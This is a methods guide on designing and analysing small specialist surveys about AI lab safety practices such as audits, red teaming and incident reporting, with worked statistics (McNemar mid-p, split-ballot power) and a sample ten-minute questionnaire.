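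A priced choice works best when a lab or regulator has to decide which whole practices to introduce first. It depends on believable prices, so the designer should take them from published budgets or from people who have run the practices. If the figures are uncertain, the designer can show half of the respondents a higher price for audits. If audits stay in most packages at both prices, the uncertainty matters less.

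Quadratic voting suits a list of proposals that some people support and others oppose, when the survey designer wants to know how strongly each side feels. It is the only one of the three methods that lets respondents spend their budget against a proposal. That would be useful for asking about pausing development or notifying other labs, but less useful for the practices at the top of the 2023 list, which hardly anyone opposed.

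The main drawback of quadratic voting is the effort it takes. In the experiment by Cavaillé and colleagues, 6% of people dropped out of the voting version and 1% out of the others. Longer lists are harder still. *Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 41 people in a laboratory a quadratic survey with either 6 or 24 options. People who first sorted the options into those they felt positive, neutral or negative about then spent longer on each option and jumped around the list less than people who voted straight away. The evidence is weak because each of the four groups had only about ten people, but a sorting step is easy to add to a long list.

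Even people used to the method may prefer something simpler. The forum LessWrong, whose users often discuss AI safety, had offered quadratic voting in its annual review of posts. In *Do you want quadratic voting in the Final Voting Phase?*, an organiser of the 2020 review leaned towards keeping only a seven-button scale, because a separate voting system didn't seem worth the extra complexity.

Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that ratings with an importance question may be enough for less politicised issues, where people have less reason to exaggerate out of party loyalty. Most safety practices probably fall into this group. For a panel of 50 specialists, best–worst scaling or an importance question is therefore a more practical way to distinguish among popular practices. Researchers can save the budget question for the one or two resources that a lab actually has to divide.

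## Putting a survey together for a small panel of specialists

A panel of about 50 specialists won't have the patience to answer questions in every format, so the designer has to start from the decision the survey should inform.

| Decision | Question to ask | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any serious objection to the practice? | Plain rating, with a request for reasons | How many object, and why |
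| How strict should a rule be? | Item-specific question | Number choosing each option |
| How much cost is acceptable? | Conditional question, or a ladder of rising costs | Support at each cost |
| Which practice should come first? | Best–worst task, or picking a fixed number from a longer list | Counts for each practice, compared with chance |
| How should a lab divide staff or computing power? | Budget allocation | Median and full spread |
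| How much would the practice achieve? | Estimates of harm with and without it | Median reduction and full spread |

The designer should drop any question whose answer could not change the decision the survey is meant to inform. For example, a new survey hardly needs to ask whether labs should assess risks before release, unless it also asks how or when they should do it, or what they should give up to do it.

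### How many people to invite

Response rates in this field vary a lot. The 2023 survey had a response rate of 55%, and the 2024 survey had one of 25%. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Getting 50 responses would require inviting about 90 people at the 55% rate, 200 at 25%, or 250 at 20%. The field may not have 250 people with real expertise in the subject.

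A short questionnaire helps people finish. In the 2024 survey, 29 people started but didn't finish, and the analysis excluded their answers. If they had all finished, the response rate would have been 35%. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* describes the survey as "long and demanding" and also cites the August holidays as a cause. Schuett and colleagues sent everyone a reminder and sent further emails in the last three days, partly because spam filters might have caught the automatic invitations.

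### Why half a panel is too small

The usual way to find out whether a stated cost changes people's answers is a split-ballot experiment. In a panel of 51, that means 25 people answer one version and 26 the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, the standard approximation requires

2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂ ≥ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/25 + 1/26),

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of agreement with the two versions. The arcsine corrects for the fact that shares near 100% vary less from sample to sample. The right-hand side is 0.78. If p₁ is 98%, the first term is 2.86, so the second can be at most about 2.07, which makes p₂ about 74%.

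Even that is optimistic, because Fisher's exact test, a common choice for counts this small, would detect a fall from 98% to 74% only about 60% of the time. Agreement would have to fall to about 68% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A regulator would want to know if a tradeoff turned one specialist in eight against a practice, but this experiment would probably miss it.

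### Having everyone answer both versions

A small panel can do much better if everyone answers both versions. Suppose that 51 specialists say whether a lab should commission an audit, first with no cost mentioned and then at a stated cost:

| | Support at the stated cost | No support at the stated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Support with no cost mentioned | 42 | 8 |
| No support with no cost mentioned | 0 | 1 |

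Support falls from 50 people (98%) to 42 (82%). The McNemar test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no answers, uses only the eight people who switched. If the cost made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to switch in either direction, and the chance that all eight would switch the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. If two separate halves of the panel gave nearly the same percentages (24 of 25 and 21 of 26), Fisher's test would give a p-value of 19%.

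With so few switchers, the exact version of the test is too cautious. The mid-p version counts the probability of the observed result at half weight:

mid-p = 2 × P(X ≤ k) − P(X = k),

where k is the number who switched in the less common direction and X is the number of heads in as many coin tosses as there were switchers. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions and found that mid-p worked better than the exact test. A common rule, which *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* follows in comparing two computer models, is to use mid-p when there are fewer than 20 switchers.

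With mid-p, the result is significant if five people switch the same way and nobody switches the other way (p = 0.031). If all switches go the same way, a panel of 51 then has about an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point fall, from 98% to 85%. The split panel needs a fall of 30 points.

This works because someone can support an audit in general and reject it at a certain cost without contradicting themselves. A statement and its reverse still have to go to different people.

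### When the first answer shapes the second

Researchers have three main worries about asking the same people twice. The first question may draw attention to particular considerations, respondents may want to look consistent, and they may guess the purpose of the study and answer to fit it.

The evidence on repeated questions comes from students and the general public, not AI specialists. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) reported six studies in which repeated questions tended to give the same results as ordinary experiments, with much more precision. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran a much larger test, with 13,163 US adults, in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. They found that repetition made measured effects slightly smaller, but still recommended it in most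 cases. They also found it suitable when the two questions were close together, as they must be in a ten-minute survey.

The designer should randomly assign half of the panel to see the plain question first and half to see the one with the tradeoff first. Suppose that true support is 98% without the tradeoff and 78% with it, and that respondents' wish to be consistent moves support on the second question 4 points towards support on the first. The first answers show a drop of 20 points. The second answers show 94% support without the tradeoff and 82% with it, a drop of 12 points, so the average drop over both orders is 16. Randomizing the order makes the bias visible but doesn't remove it from the average. The first answers alone are still a valid split-ballot experiment.

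Carryover is the effect of the first question on the second answer. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that the combined estimate is off by half the difference between the average carryover in the two orders. They reanalysed an experiment in which 453 people gave their views on spending, described either as "welfare" or as "assistance to the poor". The standard error was 0.070 scale points using first answers only and 0.033 using both. In a panel of 51 with the same spread of answers, these would be about 0.21 and 0.10. The effect was about 0.28 points, so the smaller panel could detect it only by using both answers.

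Liu and Zhang advise against testing for carryover first and combining the answers only if the test finds none. Even with 453 people, the test could reliably detect only a carryover difference of 0.34 points or more, which is larger than the effect itself. In their calculations, 95% confidence intervals from this procedure could contain the true effect as little as 43% of the time.

They recommend reporting how large the carryover difference would have to be to make a significant result non-significant. As a multiple of the estimated effect, it is

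2 × (1 − 1.96/|t|),

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. In the panel of 51, t would be about 2.8, so the multiple would be about 0.6. In the eight papers that Liu and Zhang examined, the carryover difference averaged 0.35 times the effect. The result would survive a difference of that size, though not by a wide margin. Only carryover that exaggerates the effect is a threat here. The wish to be consistent makes the effect look smaller, so it can hide a real drop in support but can't create a false one.

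Asking more questions could also make people quit. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the expected gain in precision assumes the design doesn't shrink the sample. In the spending experiment, the second answer cut the variance by 78%, so the estimate would still have been more precise if a few people had quit. Losing people is a bigger problem if those who leave are the ones who dislike the practices.

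### A ten-minute questionnaire for five practices

The questionnaire below is for a standards body that can add one or two requirements and wants to know which ones specialists would put first and which they would support at a real cost. The practices are:

- **Risk assessment:** a written assessment of the model's risks, signed by the chief executive
- **Capability tests:** tests of whether the model could help someone to build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack
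- **Outside audit:** four weeks in which auditors can examine the model's internals and training records and interview safety staff
- **Outside red teaming:** two weeks in which 20 outsiders try to make the model misbehave
- **Incident reporting:** a report to the government within 72 hours of any serious accident or near miss

For the *plain rating*, specialists answer the question "From January 2028, should an AI company do this for its most capable model?" on a scale from "definitely should not" to "definitely should", or choose "I don't know".

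*Tradeoff condition.* "Suppose this would take 20 of the company's 100 safety researchers away from other safety research for three months. Should the company do it, or leave them on their other work?" The answer choices are the same, plus "I don't accept these as the options".

In the best–worst task, the respondent answers this question: "Suppose all five would take the same staff and time. Which should the company introduce first, and which could it most easily do without?" The respondent then answers the same question about the remaining three.

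Two questions cover each person's reasons. The first is "What was the main reason for your answer about this practice?" The software chooses a practice that the person supported when no cost was mentioned but not when one was. If there isn't one, it chooses a practice the person opposed, or else the one they ranked last. The second is what would change their mind about the practice they ranked first.

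| Order | Part | Estimated minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions and descriptions | 1 |
| 2 or 3, at random | Five plain ratings | 2 |
| 3 or 2, at random | Five ratings with the cost | 2 |
| 4 | Best–worst task | 1 |
| 5 | Two requests for reasons | 3 |
| 6 | Respondent's field and type of employer | 1 |

The estimates allow 20 to 25 seconds per rating. In 2023, people took less than 15, but most of the statements were shorter.

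This survey compares ratings given with and without a stated tradeoff. If the order were fixed, it would be impossible to separate the effect of the tradeoff from the effect of having just answered a similar question. A survey that doesn't make this comparison should ask for the ratings without a tradeoff first.

The questions describe each practice as requiring staff because many safety specialists wouldn't mind a delay. They assume 20 researchers for every practice, which makes the answers comparable but is artificial, since incident reporting is unlikely to need that many. Some people may reject that premise in the question on incident reporting, and the standards body would need realistic estimates before it wrote a rule.

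In the best–worst task, each person ranks all five practices in four picks. The first pick, the best, beats the other four practices, and the second, the worst, loses to the remaining three. That settles seven of the ten pairs, and the last two picks settle the rest, so a list this short doesn't need repeated sets. If 50 people chose at random, each practice would come first about 10 times, and usually between 5 and 15 times. To show that the panel prefers one practice to another, at least 33 of the 50 must rank it higher. If the designer tests all ten pairs, a strict correction for multiple comparisons raises that to 36.

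The questionnaire deliberately asks for a reason only twice. The 2024 survey invited comments on all 27 measures and received about 120 pages of them, but only 24 of the 76 experts commented on feasibility. The 2023 survey didn't ask for reasons, so we can't tell from its results why one specialist strongly disagreed with red teaming.

A few people should test the draft while thinking aloud. Saeri and colleagues did this with six experts and learned that their threshold for "catastrophic" financial loss, $10 billion, was too low because some risks already caused more damage than that each year. They raised it to $100 billion but left the level below unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion fell into neither level. A designer should therefore test the draft again after changing it. If every tester accepts the stated tradeoff, the sacrifice is probably too small, and the survey will again find near-universal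 agreement.

### What to settle before the first invitation

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the answers. Schuett and colleagues did this and listed their departures from the plan, including regressions they dropped because the sample was too small. Running the whole analysis on invented answers for 50 people reveals such problems before the survey starts.

The plan should name one main comparison, such as support for audits with and without the tradeoff stated. If all five practices count equally, the usual correction for multiple tests requires the smallest p-value to be below 1%. Seven people would then have to switch the same way, instead of the five needed for a single comparison.

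The plan should also specify the version of the test, because a researcher who chooses it after seeing the answers can pick the one that gives the conclusion they prefer. For the gap between risk assessment and red teaming in 2023, the most lopsided split gives a p-value of about 6% by the exact test but 3% by mid-p. Even 3% would be a weak basis for a ranking, because this gap is the widest of ten.

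The plan should also define support, for instance as an answer of "probably should" or "definitely should", and set a closing date. It should include a rule for unfinished questionnaires, preferably one that keeps the completed parts.

The analysis needs a separate rule for "I don't know" answers. In 2023, support for enterprise risk management was 57% in the whole panel but 76% among those with an opinion. A report should give both figures, because the first shows how much of the panel is ready to back the practice and the second shows how informed opinion divides. In the paired comparison, someone who moves from "definitely should" to "I don't know" has stopped supporting the practice. The main analysis should count this as a switch, and a second analysis should leave such people out. People who reject the premise of the cost question should be handled the same way in both analyses.

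Saeri and colleagues let experts rate only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of the 272 experts rated each risk. In a panel of 50, the same proportions would leave 6 to 30 people per question. A small survey works better if it covers practices that most of the panel knows and includes an "I don't know" option for those who don't.

### How to report the results

The report should include every question in full, with its answer options and instructions, and the number of people who chose each answer, as Schuett and colleagues did. It should also list how many people the researchers invited, how many began the survey and how many finished it.

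A report that uses the word "consensus" should define it. For ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, Saeri and colleagues required more than 60% of responses to be at the median and at least 90% to be within one point of it. By that rule, 17 of the 50 statements from 2023 reached consensus, or 19 if "I don't know" responses are excluded. Defining consensus as majority agreement would raise the count to 49.

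The report should present results from different question formats side by side. An invented example is "Of 51 specialists, 50 supported outside audits when the question named no cost, 42 supported them when audits would occupy 20 safety researchers for three months, and 19 ranked them first." The report should also give results based only on each specialist's first answer, so readers can see how much question order mattered.

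A report shouldn't claim that one practice has priority over another based on ratings alone. If the survey didn't make people choose between practices, the report can only state which ones had more support.

### A checklist for judging a published survey

- **Does the publication print the exact question?** If it gives only a headline figure, readers can't tell what people agreed to.
- **Who was in the sample?** Look for the rule for choosing people, the response rate and the number who quit. For a public poll, look for the panel's quality checks.
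- **Could a reasonable person have said no?** If no question in the survey drew much opposition, the wording may be too vague or the answers too obvious.
- **Did the question name a cost?** Check how large it was and whether these respondents would have minded it.
- **Could people endorse everything?** If so, ignore small differences among the most popular practices.
- **What happened to "I don't know"?** Recalculate the main percentage with and without these answers.
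- **Does a comparison between groups count each person once?** Fifty ratings from one person aren't fifty independent opinions.
- **Does the conclusion match the question?** Someone who thinks a practice would be effective may not want labs to adopt it, and someone who wants labs to adopt it may not want a law requiring it.
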